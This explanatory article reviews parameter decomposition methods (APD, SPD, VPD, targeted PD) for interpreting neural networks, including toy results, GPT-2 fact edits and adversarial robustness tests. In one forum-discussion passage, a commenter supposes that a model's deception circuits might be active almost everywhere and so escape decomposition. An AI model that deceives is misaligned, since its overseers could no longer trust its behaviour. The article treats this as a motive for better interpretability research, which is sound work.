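| 40 features, with an added identity matrix | Failed | Similarity 1.000, length 103.1% |
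| Compressed computation, one layer | Output matrix split into 100 parts | Output matrix kept as one block of rank 50 |
| Compressed computation, three layers | Struggled | 102 functions found, output matrices kept as one block of rank 51 |

With an identity matrix added in the middle, the superposition model computes $\text{ReLU}(W^\top I W x + b)$. The identity matrix doesn't change its input, but the decomposition now has to handle a matrix that the network uses on almost every input. In the smaller version, five subcomponents should match the columns of $W$, and two more should make up the identity, which has rank two. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix, used five and two, and left the rest close to zero. This is some evidence against feature splitting, because a transcoder could add a latent for each of the five features that pass through the identity matrix, while SPD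 used only two subcomponents for it. The paper describes APD's failure on this network only in words, so it is hard to judge how badly APD did.

In the one-layer compressed-computation network, SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, and each used almost the same neurons as the original network used for that function. In the output matrix, it found 50 subcomponents that were all active whichever input was present, so they formed a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's 100 parts were a mistake caused by a bad choice of $k$.

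The number 50 depends on $\beta_3$. Setting $\beta_3$ too high made SPD also split the output matrix into roughly one part per function, but many of these parts kept small importances for other functions, and the reconstruction error rose. Setting it too low made several subcomponents of the input matrix active for the same function. A researcher can look for these symptoms without knowing the correct decomposition. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest inserting an identity matrix and checking whether SPD recovers it as one high-rank component.

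The deeper network computes 102 functions with 51 neurons in three MLPs. SPD found a group of subcomponents for each function across the three input matrices, whereas APD had struggled with networks of more than two layers. However, SPD's results for the two- and three-layer networks varied with the random starting values. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents relied on their neurons slightly more than the original network did, which Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain.

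### Grouping subcomponents

A subcomponent is a rank-one part of one matrix, but a mechanism may need several ranks or several layers. In the three-layer network, the computation of a single function is split into subcomponents in different matrices. Subcomponents can also be meaningful only as a group. The 50 in the output matrix are always active together, so many other sets of 50 would add up to the same matrix and work equally well.

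In the toy models, the researchers knew the mechanisms in advance and could see which subcomponents belonged together. Grouping the subcomponents of a language model requires an algorithm. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one with VPD in 2026. It follows the same principle as APD, merging subcomponents when doing so shortens the description of which ones are active. They seldom used it, because most subcomponents in their language model were interpretable individually.

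The algorithm compares importances only at the same token position. It could therefore miss the connection between an induction head's query and key subcomponents, which may never be active at the same position. An induction head is an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.

### Objections to the toy evidence

When Bushnaq and colleagues announced SPD on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that the method revealed almost nothing about the compressed-computation network. The input matrix reads 100 directions from a space of 1,000 dimensions, where they are easy to tell apart. The output matrix has to turn the activity of 50 neurons into 100 answers, which is harder, and SPD had not split it into parts. The commenter suspected that, given any linear map, SPD could find only an exact set of separate directions or the entire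 map.

One author replied that the result depends on what the network does next. A ReLU follows the input matrix and responds differently to different inputs, so SPD can split that matrix. If the network applies one linear map to every input, SPD should return one linear map.

This raised a worry that SPD might struggle to split any MLP output matrix in a transformer, since each one writes to the residual stream, which has a direct path to the model's predictions. The author accepted that many might stay whole but did not see this as a fault, because when functions share neurons, reading out each answer separately adds a lot of noise, and a single map for all of them usually works better. The author had assumed the opposite in earlier theoretical work, until Linda Linsefors, a researcher who later worked on VPD, pointed out the error. The commenter doubted that the argument about noise applied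 to real models, which might arrange their features so that interference between them is useful.

VPD's later results suggest that output matrices can be split in one small language model. In the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, no layer used more than 92 subcomponents on average per token position, counting all six of its matrices. An output matrix in that model can have a rank of 768, so it could need hundreds of subcomponents alone if it acted as one indivisible map. The decomposed model only approximately reproduced the original, so the rest of the matrix may still contribute weakly.

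The commenter also thought that SPD could not find more subcomponents than the larger dimension of a matrix. None of the toy models tests this. The input matrix yielded 100 subcomponents, which is more than its rank of 50 but far less than its larger dimension of 1,000. The author saw no reason for such a limit and reported going well beyond it on a matrix from a tiny language model, but warned that the result was very preliminary.

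Another objection was that mechanisms in superposition share weights, so their weights should sum to more than the network's. The author answered that they sum exactly to the network's weights in the known theoretical constructions, and that a network can't contain more independent circuits than it has weights.

The most damaging objection concerned the network itself. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) argued in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that it does not really compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. The residual stream stores the inputs along random directions that overlap slightly, so each output also picks up small amounts of the other inputs. The MLP therefore has to correct this mixing as well as compute the ReLUs. In effect, its target is

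$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the mixing matrix $M$ describes the correction.

For an input between $-1$ and 1, outputting zero instead of the ReLU gives an average squared error of $1/6$. A baseline network that computes 50 functions perfectly and outputs zero for the other 50 therefore has an average error of $1/12$, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06, which looked like evidence that it could compute more functions than it had neurons. But when Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, training no longer beat the baseline. For small amounts of mixing, the advantage grew almost in proportion to the amount. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, the error immediately rose to the baseline or above.

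In the forum discussion, the SPD author agreed that the network was "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped". SPD's input subcomponents still match what the trained weights do, whatever the reason the network learned those weights, but they do not show that SPD can handle computation in superposition. The output matrix is even weaker evidence, because Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure whether it contained one mechanism or 100, and SPD's own result helped persuade them that it was one.

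Later work produced a better test case, a similar network without the residual connection. This network does appear to compute in superposition if training penalises the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Its mechanism is largely known, so researchers can check decompositions against it.

### Induction heads and GPT-2

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith extended SPD to transformers. The original causal-importance network processes each token position separately, which causes problems with text. In their example, "bank" appears twice, first for a river bank and then just before "manager". If both occurrences enter a matrix as the same vector, they must get the same importance, although the second probably matters more for what follows. They therefore added a small attention layer that gives the network information about other positions. This slowed training on sequences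 of 1,024 tokens from nine steps a second to six.

They also added a reconstruction loss that sets every mask to its importance, with no random draw. This gives a steadier signal but tests only one combination of removals. Two subcomponents that cancel each other out could both look unimportant, because removing both changes nothing. The random masks are still needed to catch such cases.

The first test was a toy transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer, and no MLPs. It receives 64 tokens, with a special marker at a random position and again at the end, and has to output the token that followed the first marker. The expected solution has two steps. In the first layer, the token after the marker attends to the previous position and stores which token was there. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the token that followed the first marker and copies its identity.

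SPD had 100 subcomponents for each of the six query, key and value matrices, but five of the matrices needed only one. The second layer's value matrix used 11, about five at a time, and Christensen and Smith think this is because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. They also found that the first step locates the preceding position by using the key matrix to make each token's representation match the position code of the next token. When they removed the position code from the query, attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

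Removing the unimportant subcomponents barely changed the model's predictions, which had a KL divergence of about 0.0001 from the original's. The attention patterns in the first layer changed much more, with a divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second. This may be because many positions in the first layer have no effect on the final answer, but it shows that matching outputs do not guarantee matching internal behaviour everywhere.

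Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used only two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf, and an importance network without the new attention layer. They do not list the matrices they decomposed, but they discuss both attention and MLP subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues later described the work once as covering a single layer and once as covering parts of the model.

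Most of the model's weights are irrelevant when the data is only two sentences, so training can use the spare subcomponents to build a new shortcut, such as one that writes "golf" directly into the output in the last layer. The subcomponents would still add up to the original weights, but the ones marked as important would not describe how GPT-2 gets its answer. Christensen and Smith countered this with partial losses, which mask a random selection of layers and leave the others unchanged. A shortcut then can't rely on the rest of the decomposition being in place, and it may clash with the original weights.

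The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences. This count leaves out some of the model's computation, because an attention head still spreads its attention evenly over the text when all its query and key subcomponents are inactive. In the first MLP, two subcomponents were active only for Bryant, one on "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and one on "Bryant". Another was active only on "Woods". When Christensen and Smith removed the corresponding directions from GPT-2's original weights, the probability of the right sport fell sharply. For Bryant, removing both directions had the largest effect. The prediction for the other sentence changed little. They also ran a check on 100 synthetic facts. After the edit for Woods, the model could still name him when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit affected only the path from the athlete to the sport.

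They suggest that GPT-2 may store some such facts as early as the first MLP, whereas earlier work had pointed to the middle layers. The edits show that these directions matter for the two answers, but they are weaker evidence about where the fact is stored, because the first MLP processes the athletes' names before any later layer can use them. Removing a direction that helps the model recognise "Woods" could also lower the probability of "golf", even if a later layer stored the link between Woods and golf.

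## Worst-case ablation and the decomposition of a whole language model

Random masks can detect that two subcomponents cancel each other out, but they underestimate the error from removing only one of them. Suppose one subcomponent adds +1 to an output, another adds −1, and the causal-importance network gives both an importance of 0. Removing both changes nothing. Scaling each by an independent mask drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 makes the output the difference between two random numbers, with a mean squared error of 1/6. The worst mask keeps one subcomponent whole and removes the other, which gives a squared error of 1.

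This gap can change what the decomposition learns, because training trades off the error against the minimality loss. Suppose each important subcomponent adds 0.1 to the minimality loss. The total loss is then 0.2 if both are labelled important. If both are labelled unimportant, it is about 0.17 under random masks and 1 under the worst mask. Training with random masks therefore favours labelling both unimportant, which is wrong. The gap also grows with the number of subcomponents. A hundred pairs that add +0.1 and −0.1 still have a mean squared error of about 0.17 under random masks, but removing all the negative subcomponents shifts the output by 10, a squared error of 100.

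Bushnaq and colleagues write in the VPD paper that they had underestimated this problem. Random masks were enough for many toy networks, but the faults appeared when the researchers moved to language models. VPD keeps the random masks and adds a search for the most damaging ones.

### Mechanistic faithfulness

The second half of APD's parameter linearity already asked that, on any input, the output survive every combination of full or partial ablations of the unimportant components. The VPD paper calls this mechanistic faithfulness. In terms of the draws $r$ that set SPD's masks, the requirement is

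$$f(x \mid W'(r)) \approx f(x \mid W) \quad \text{for every choice of } r \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $r$ now stands for the whole list of values, one for each subcomponent at each token position. The pair that adds +1 and −1 can satisfy parameter faithfulness and still fail this test.

Mechanistic faithfulness matters because it lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose a network needs components A and B for one text, and B and C for another. In a mechanistically faithful decomposition, a network made of A, B and C works on both texts, because the component each text doesn't need does no harm. Researchers could then build an account of the whole network from explanations of single texts. As in APD, the requirement also excludes a collection of unrelated specialized components, such as one per training input.

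### Searching for the worst masks

There are too many combinations of masks to test them all, so VPD uses gradient ascent to search for ones that cause large errors. It computes how the error changes with each $r$, moves each $r$ in the direction that increases the error, and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. For the pair above, if the values start at 0.6 and 0.4, the squared error is 0.04 and the slopes are 0.4 and −0.4. With a step size of 0.5, the values become 0.8 and 0.2 and the error rises to 0.36. The next step would reach 1.4 and −0.4, which VPD clips to 1 and 0, giving an error of 1. A mask never falls below its subcomponent's causal importance, so the search can ablate each subcomponent only as far as the causal-importance network predicts it is removable.

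Restarting the search on every batch of text would take many steps in a language model. VPD instead keeps the values of $r$, which the paper calls sources, from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step. Meanwhile, the subcomponents and the causal-importance network are trained to reduce the error that the sources cause. Each place in the batch has its own sources but receives a new text every time, which makes it harder for the sources to adapt to one text. Training might still push the sources into a region where they no longer expose weaknesses. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start new sources on each batch, take more steps, and use the same sources for all the texts in the batch.

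The random and adversarial losses have equal weight. According to the paper, the random loss mainly prevents training from stalling early. Each training step masks a random selection of the weight matrices, from one to all of them. This replaces SPD's layerwise loss, which needed a separate forward pass for every matrix.

VPD also replaces the small causal-importance network for each subcomponent with a single transformer, which takes in the activations entering all the matrices, at all positions in the text, and outputs every importance. Bushnaq and colleagues also corrected a fault in SPD that had allowed masks to become slightly negative. After the correction, the spurious splitting that SPD showed when the weight on minimality was too high largely disappeared.

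### An exact sum and simpler pieces

SPD's subcomponents add up only approximately to the original weights. VPD makes the sum exact by giving each matrix a Δ-component, which is whatever remains after subtracting all the subcomponents:

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c U^l_c (V^l_c)^\top$$

If the subcomponents of a matrix with rows $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ add up to a matrix with rows $(2.9, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, the Δ-component has 0.1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its causal importance is 0 by definition, so the random and adversarial masks can remove it at any time. A Δ-component can have any rank, so a large one could perform a complicated computation that no subcomponent describes. VPD therefore also penalises the mean square of its entries. In the language model, the mean square ended at 0.0000024, a typical difference of about 0.0015 per weight.

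VPD also has to deal with rank-one matrices that contain more than one mechanism. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a rank-one matrix is the sum of two other rank-one matrices, and the network needs each of those two for four tokens in a batch, but never both for the same token. The merged matrix is then important on eight tokens, while the separate ones are important on four each. The importances add up to eight either way, so the minimality loss does not favor separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this fault in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did two unrelated things depending on whether its read vector gave a positive or negative result.

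Their remedy is a frequency penalty that rises slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important:

$$L_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{l} \sum_c s^l_c \log_2 (1 + s^l_c)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $s^l_c$ is the sum of a subcomponent's importances over them, each raised to the power $p$. Before the division by $T$, the penalty is $8 \log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ for the merged matrix and $2 \cdot 4 \log_2 5 \approx 18.6$ for the separate ones together, so separating them lowers the penalty. The logarithm comes from an argument about description length. An error in a frequently used subcomponent affects more predictions, so that subcomponent's description needs more digits to keep the total error the same. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this penalty largely by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best one.

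For the language model, the full loss was

$$L = 0.5\, L_{\text{adv}} + 0.5\, L_{\text{stoch}} + 0.0002\, L_{\text{min}} + 0.0001\, L_{\text{freq}} + 10^7 L_{\Delta}$$

The exponent $p$ fell from 2 to 0.4 during training. Large values make the optimisation easier, and small ones bring the penalty closer to a count of the important subcomponents.

### Decomposing the language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which they trained on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights. It did not split the remaining weights, which convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into token predictions.

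VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one millionth. At a typical token position, about 205 of these (2.1%) had a causal importance above zero. Layers 0 to 3 had 3,709, 848, 1,943 and 3,472 alive subcomponents, respectively. Runs that started with half, twice or four times as many subcomponents ended up using about the same number.

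VPD can find more subcomponents than a matrix's rank, but in layer 1 every matrix had fewer alive subcomponents than its maximum possible rank of 768. The query, key, value and output matrices had 15, 48, 226 and 97, and the two MLP matrices had 462 between them. If the matrices have full rank, their alive subcomponents cannot add up to them, and the rest of the weights must be in pieces that the causal-importance network almost never marks as necessary.

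Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the remaining pieces work using cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 6.7%. None of the masked runs below includes the Δ-component.

| Masks | Validation loss | Typical probability of the next token | Pretraining compute recovered |
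|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| Keep all subcomponents | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 5.8% | 26.9% |
| Keep only importances above 0 | 2.94 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| Keep only importances above 0.1 | 2.95 | 5.2% | 11.3% |
| Use the importances as masks | 2.99 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Keep only importances above 0.5 | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8.0% |

Pretraining compute recovered compares the masked model with earlier stages of the original one. A value of 8% means the masked model predicts text no better than the original did after 8% of its training. Models improve very slowly towards the end of training, so even a small increase in loss lowers the value a lot. The first 0.01 of extra loss reduces it from 100% to 82%. The only comparable figure that Bushnaq and colleagues found was 10%, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder. They warn that the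 comparison is rough, because the two models may not have been trained equally efficiently.

Random masks give a lower loss than removing everything unimportant, presumably because they keep half of each unimportant subcomponent on average. So these subcomponents still carry some useful information. Training with the importances directly as masks could have improved the lower rows of the table, but VPD deliberately omits this. Bushnaq and colleagues found that such training reaches almost perfect scores without capturing more of the model's computation.

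### An attention behaviour spread over several heads

An attention head decides how much information to take from each earlier token by computing a score for every pair of positions. The query matrix acts on the current token, the key matrix acts on the earlier one, and the score is the dot product of the results. Once VPD has split both matrices, the score of head $h$ becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents, apart from a constant scale:

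$$\text{score}_h = \sum_{c, c'} (V_{Q,c} \cdot x)\,\big(U^h_{Q,c} \cdot R_\tau U^h_{K,c'}\big)\,(V_{K,c'} \cdot x')$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the activations at the current and the earlier position. The outer factors measure how strongly each token activates its subcomponent. The middle factor measures how strongly the head responds to that pair of subcomponents when the tokens are $\tau$ positions apart. The distance matters because the model applies a position-dependent rotation, represented by $R_\tau$, to its query and key vectors. Suppose two vectors line up at a distance of one token, and the angle between them grows by 30 degrees with each further token. Their overlap is 1 at distance one, 0 at distance four and −1 at distance seven, so the head responds more strongly to this pair when the tokens are close together.

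Layer 1 has 720 pairs of alive query and key subcomponents, and one pair produces most of the attention to recent tokens. Its query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and its key subcomponent on 99.8%, and their interaction is strongest at short distances. The pair has large weights in head 1, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and in several other heads that do the same thing less strongly. Researchers would normally attribute this behaviour to a "previous-token head" such as head 1.

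Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by removing the layer's query subcomponents. Removing the one in this pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing others made no visible difference. The heads therefore share one mechanism that determines which tokens they attend to. They seem to carry different information from those tokens, since the parts of the residual stream they read from overlap no more than random matrices would. A single head can read from only 128 of the 768 dimensions, so using several may let the model copy more from the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak.

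The same query subcomponent also works with another key subcomponent, which is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to recent boundaries in the text. Some heads respond to boundaries a few tokens back and others to much more distant ones.

In a forum discussion of Bushnaq and colleagues' results, a commenter asked whether VPD depends on finding components that matter on only a few tokens, and worried that the most important circuits, such as those behind deception, might be active much more often. One author replied that VPD had found the previous-token pair, which the model uses almost everywhere, but accepted that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. Two circuits that are both often active should be separable as long as they aren't perfectly correlated, but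 the author did not know whether VPD could separate them in practice.

### Attribution graphs

Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs to follow a prediction through all four layers. Each node is a subcomponent at a token position. The strength of a connection between two nodes is the derivative of the later subcomponent's activation with respect to the earlier one's, multiplied by the earlier subcomponent's activation and importance. The calculation blocks any path through a third subcomponent, so it measures only direct effects.

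Even a short prompt uses hundreds of subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They pruned the graph for this prediction in three ways:

| Masks during pruning | Subcomponents left | "her", importances as masks | "her", random masks | "her", adversarial masks |
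|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances as masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The graph with six subcomponents is easy to read. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb and make an object pronoun more likely. But the graph gives "her" a much higher probability than the original model does, which suggests that something is missing. The six subcomponents are enough to predict "her", but they do not show how the model suppresses computations that would predict other words.

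Another example shows more directly why the choice of masks matters. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention subcomponents in layer 1 from the original model reduces that probability to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same subcomponents from the pruned graph, the probability fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed at about 1.000 with the importances as masks. They suspect that much of the earlier research on subnetworks has the same problem, because it seldom tests worst-case ablations.

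An attribution graph is not a full explanation, even if it passes the adversarial test. It gives each connection a single strength but doesn't show how one activation depends on another, so nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. Its gradients also underestimate the effect of ablations when a softmax is saturated, as APD's attributions did. Bushnaq and colleagues examined only the main paths and did not try to understand all 150 subcomponents.

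A full account would have to describe how subcomponents interact in the nonlinear neurons of the MLPs. As a rough measure, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated how often two subcomponents make large contributions to the same neurons on the same tokens. Many of the strong interactions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost all the others. A network with this structure would be easier to study than one in which everything interacts, but they describe the result as very preliminary.

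### Changing emoticons by hand

If a subcomponent has one clear function, researchers should be able to change the model's behaviour by editing it. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in an MLP output matrix in layer 2 that respond to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same characters elsewhere. They picked one, kept its read vector, and replaced its write vector with one that makes the token "o" more likely:

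$$W' = W - \Big( U + \alpha \frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|} \Big) V^\top$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction that raises the probability of "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The sign is negative because this subcomponent's read vector gives negative values on emoticons. Without further training, the edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that learns a low-rank matrix to add to an existing one. They trained LoRAs on 10 or 947 examples, each containing an emoticon's first token and the 20 tokens on either side. The training rewarded the model for predicting "o" after that token and penalised changes to its other predictions.

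At a given probability of "o", the LoRAs trained on 947 examples changed the model's other predictions less than the manual edit did, both near emoticons and across the whole dataset. The LoRAs trained on 10 examples changed them less near emoticons but more across the dataset. In its summary, Goodfire describes the edit's side effects as about as low as those of fine-tuning and acknowledges that a performance gap remains.

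Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents for them and nothing else. They measured the probability of "o" only where the subcomponent they had edited was active, so they learned little about emoticons that the other five handle. Goodfire's statement that the edited model turns all emoticons into shocked faces therefore goes further than what they measured.

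### How much robustness is enough?

The decomposition holds up against a short adversarial search but fails against a longer one. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model on 128 texts of 512 tokens:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 80 steps, the divergence is already about as large as that between two models that disagree almost completely about which of two tokens comes next. At 320 steps, the masked model's predictions are almost unrelated to the original's. The search could ablate only what the causal-importance network had marked as removable, so by the strict definition this decomposition is not mechanistically faithful. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is less robust than they would like, but they expect that better search methods could make future decompositions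 much more robust.

However, they argue that complete robustness would be too strict a standard. When a network has many circuits in superposition, the circuits interfere slightly with one another. For example, a network might have 1,000 circuits that it isn't using on some input, of which half add 0.01 to an output and half subtract 0.01, so that together they cancel. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.09, and removing any one circuit shifts it by 0.01. But a mask that removes all the negative contributions and keeps all the positive ones shifts it by 5. Robustness to that mask would require labelling most of the 1,000 circuits as important, though none of them has any real role on this input.

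*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), from Anthropic, studies a similar kind of interference in a trained one-layer transformer, where connections between unrelated features can be irrelevant or even harmful to the model's predictions. The interference is between features rather than VPD's subcomponents, but it arises from the same lack of space.

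Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to find systematic flaws and ignore such noise, so their evaluation uses the same sources for every text in a batch. Because interference varies from text to text, a mask that exploits it on one text should have little effect on the others. The results in the table come from this restricted search, so noise in individual texts does not easily explain a divergence of 40. At least some of the failure probably reflects real flaws in the decomposition.

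VPD is also stricter than necessary because it ablates subcomponents separately, even when they belong to the same component. If the pair that adds +1 and −1 were one component, a single mask would scale both, so no setting would change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters in practice. Grouping subcomponents during training, instead of afterwards, would avoid the problem.

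They are not sure how much robustness is enough, but suggest that a decomposition should survive the ablations that researchers are likely to make. Someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology, for example, needs its other abilities to remain intact, and a mask chosen for that purpose is unlikely to match the noise in an unrelated text. This standard works better for edits than for claims that something is absent, because a researcher who wants to show that a model has no other mechanism for some behaviour cannot list in advance all the ablations that might reveal one.

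### Agreement between runs

Another way to check a decomposition is to repeat it from different random starting values. If VPD finds the model's real mechanisms, separate runs should find similar ones. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each vector in one run with the most similar vector in another and averaged the cosine similarities. The averages were 0.48 for write vectors and 0.52 for read vectors, compared with 0.13 for both before training. For whole subcomponents, whose similarity depends on both vectors, the average was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Combining subcomponents into larger components raised this average only to 0.32.

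The runs therefore agreed much more than they would by chance, but far less than in SPD's toy models, where the subcomponents matched the known answers almost perfectly. Transcoders trained in the usual way agreed more closely across runs than VPD did, while those trained on the model's final output agreed about as closely as VPD or slightly less.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct decomposition, since neural networks have many equivalent ways to solve a problem and different sets of components might describe the same network equally well. They consider mechanistic faithfulness more important than agreement between runs. This is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that a particular subcomponent is the model's own mechanism for something, especially while the decomposition also fails the stricter robustness tests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal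 essay also published by Goodfire, Cammarata argues instead that researchers can understand most neurons directly and need not train a decomposition first.

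## Decomposing only the weights used on chosen inputs

A full decomposition has to account for everything a model does with its training text, which is more than someone needs to study or edit one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested running VPD on only a subset of the data, which would leave many subcomponents undiscovered but might take much less compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey developed this idea into targeted parameter decomposition (tPD). The user supplies the inputs they are interested in, called target data, which can range from two short prompts to all the code in one programming language. tPD searches for the pieces of the weights that process those inputs.

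### Why a few prompts are not enough

One approach is to run the ordinary method on the target data alone, as Christensen and Smith did with two sentences about athletes. This can find subcomponents that reproduce the model's outputs on those inputs. But a few inputs produce activations in only a few directions, so these inputs don't determine what the subcomponents do in other directions.

Take the small layer again, whose matrix $W$ has the rows $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, and suppose the only target input is $(1, 0)$. The matrix turns it into $(3, 1)$. So does the rank-one matrix

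$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3a \\ 1 & a \end{pmatrix}$$

for any number $a$. The rest of the weights, $W - P$, turn $(1, 0)$ into zero, so removing them makes no difference on the target. The two parts also add up to $W$ whatever $a$ is. The decomposition therefore passes every test on the target data, and $a$ could be anything.

The value of $a$ matters when the layer receives $(0, 1)$, which $W$ turns into $(1, 3)$. Removing $P$ leaves this result unchanged if $a$ is 0, but changes it by $(15, 5)$ if $a$ is 5. Someone who removed such a piece to edit a language model could damage its behaviour on unrelated text. They also couldn't learn what the piece does by looking at which other texts activate it, because its response to them would be partly arbitrary.

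Christensen and Smith's partial losses don't solve this problem, because they don't supply any inputs in the missing directions.

### Two streams of data

tPD therefore trains on two streams, the target data and a sample of the model's original training data. As in VPD, each matrix has a Δ-component, but VPD keeps this remainder small, while tPD lets it hold most of the model. The matrix used during training is

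$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{C} m_i\, U_i V_i^\top + m_\Delta \Big( W - \sum_{i=1}^{C} U_i V_i^\top \Big)$$

and the masks $m_i$ and $m_\Delta$ follow different rules in the two streams:

| | Target data | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Mask on each subcomponent | Adversarial or random, between its causal importance and 1 | Random, between its causal importance and 1 |
| Mask on the Δ-component | Adversarial or random, between 0 and 1 | Always 1 |
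| Penalty on causal importances | Yes | Yes, at double strength |

On target data, the subcomponents must reproduce the output without the Δ-component. On other data, the Δ-component is always intact and doesn't count towards the penalty. Training therefore moves any mechanism used only on other data into the Δ-component.

The second stream also determines $a$. For the input $(0, 1)$, with a mask $m$ on $P$ and the Δ-component intact, the result is

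$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} - (1 - m)\,a \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If $a$ is 0, the mask makes no difference and $P$ can have an importance of 0. If $a$ is 5, any mask below 1 changes the result, so $P$ needs an importance of 1 and the penalty rises. Training therefore pushes $a$ towards 0. A subcomponent can still be important on other data if the model uses the same mechanism there. The masks on other data are only random, so tPD protects less well there against the most damaging combinations of ablations.

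Vigouroux and Sharkey illustrate tPD on the five-feature network with an added identity matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues had used to test SPD. With feature 2 as the only target input, the ordinary method found the right weights for that feature in the first matrix but arbitrary weights for the other four. It also left many unused subcomponents with nonzero weights for those four features. tPD found one subcomponent per matrix, and those in the first and last matrices resembled the ones from a full decomposition.

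In the identity matrix, tPD found only the part that feature 2 passes through. If the network stores this feature along $(0.31, 0.95)$, the simplest rank-one matrix that leaves it unchanged is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.10 & 0.29 \\ 0.29 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the rest of the identity stays in the Δ-component. With three features as the target, the activations covered the whole plane and tPD recovered the complete identity matrix. So even when tPD works as intended, its subcomponents can differ from those of a full decomposition, because they describe only what the target data uses.

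In the compressed-computation network, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose three of the 100 inputs as the target. tPD found the three corresponding subcomponents in the MLP's input matrix, and they stayed inactive on the other inputs. It could start with as few as five subcomponents per matrix, while the full decomposition needed at least 100, and it took about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

### Two import statements

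Vigouroux and Sharkey checked whether tPD gives consistent answers on language models. They used the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed in full, and targeted only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Programmers almost always abbreviate these Python libraries to "np" and "pd", and the model completes both prompts correctly.

Two runs from different random starting values gave similar results, especially for the read vectors. The write vectors in the query and key matrices matched less closely. The attention score stays the same if the query and the key rotate together, so the subcomponents can drift away from the directions the original model uses. Adversarial ablation should prevent this, because it mixes subcomponents with original weights that are matched to the original directions, but some drift remained.

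Vigouroux and Sharkey then decomposed the model for each prompt separately. If tPD is consistent, decomposing the model for both prompts together should give roughly the union of the subcomponents found for each. The joint run found 77 subcomponents, of which 69 had a strong match in the single-prompt runs (18 only in the numpy run, 19 only in the pandas run and 32 in both) and eight did not.

The same two prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition. The difference is large partly because narrow target data allows tPD to merge distinct mechanisms. Suppose two subcomponents in one matrix are always active together on the target data, and their read vectors always give 2 and 3. Their combined output is then $2U_1 + 3U_2$, and a single subcomponent that writes this vector can replace both. Other texts might use one without the other, but the target data doesn't require tPD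 to separate them.

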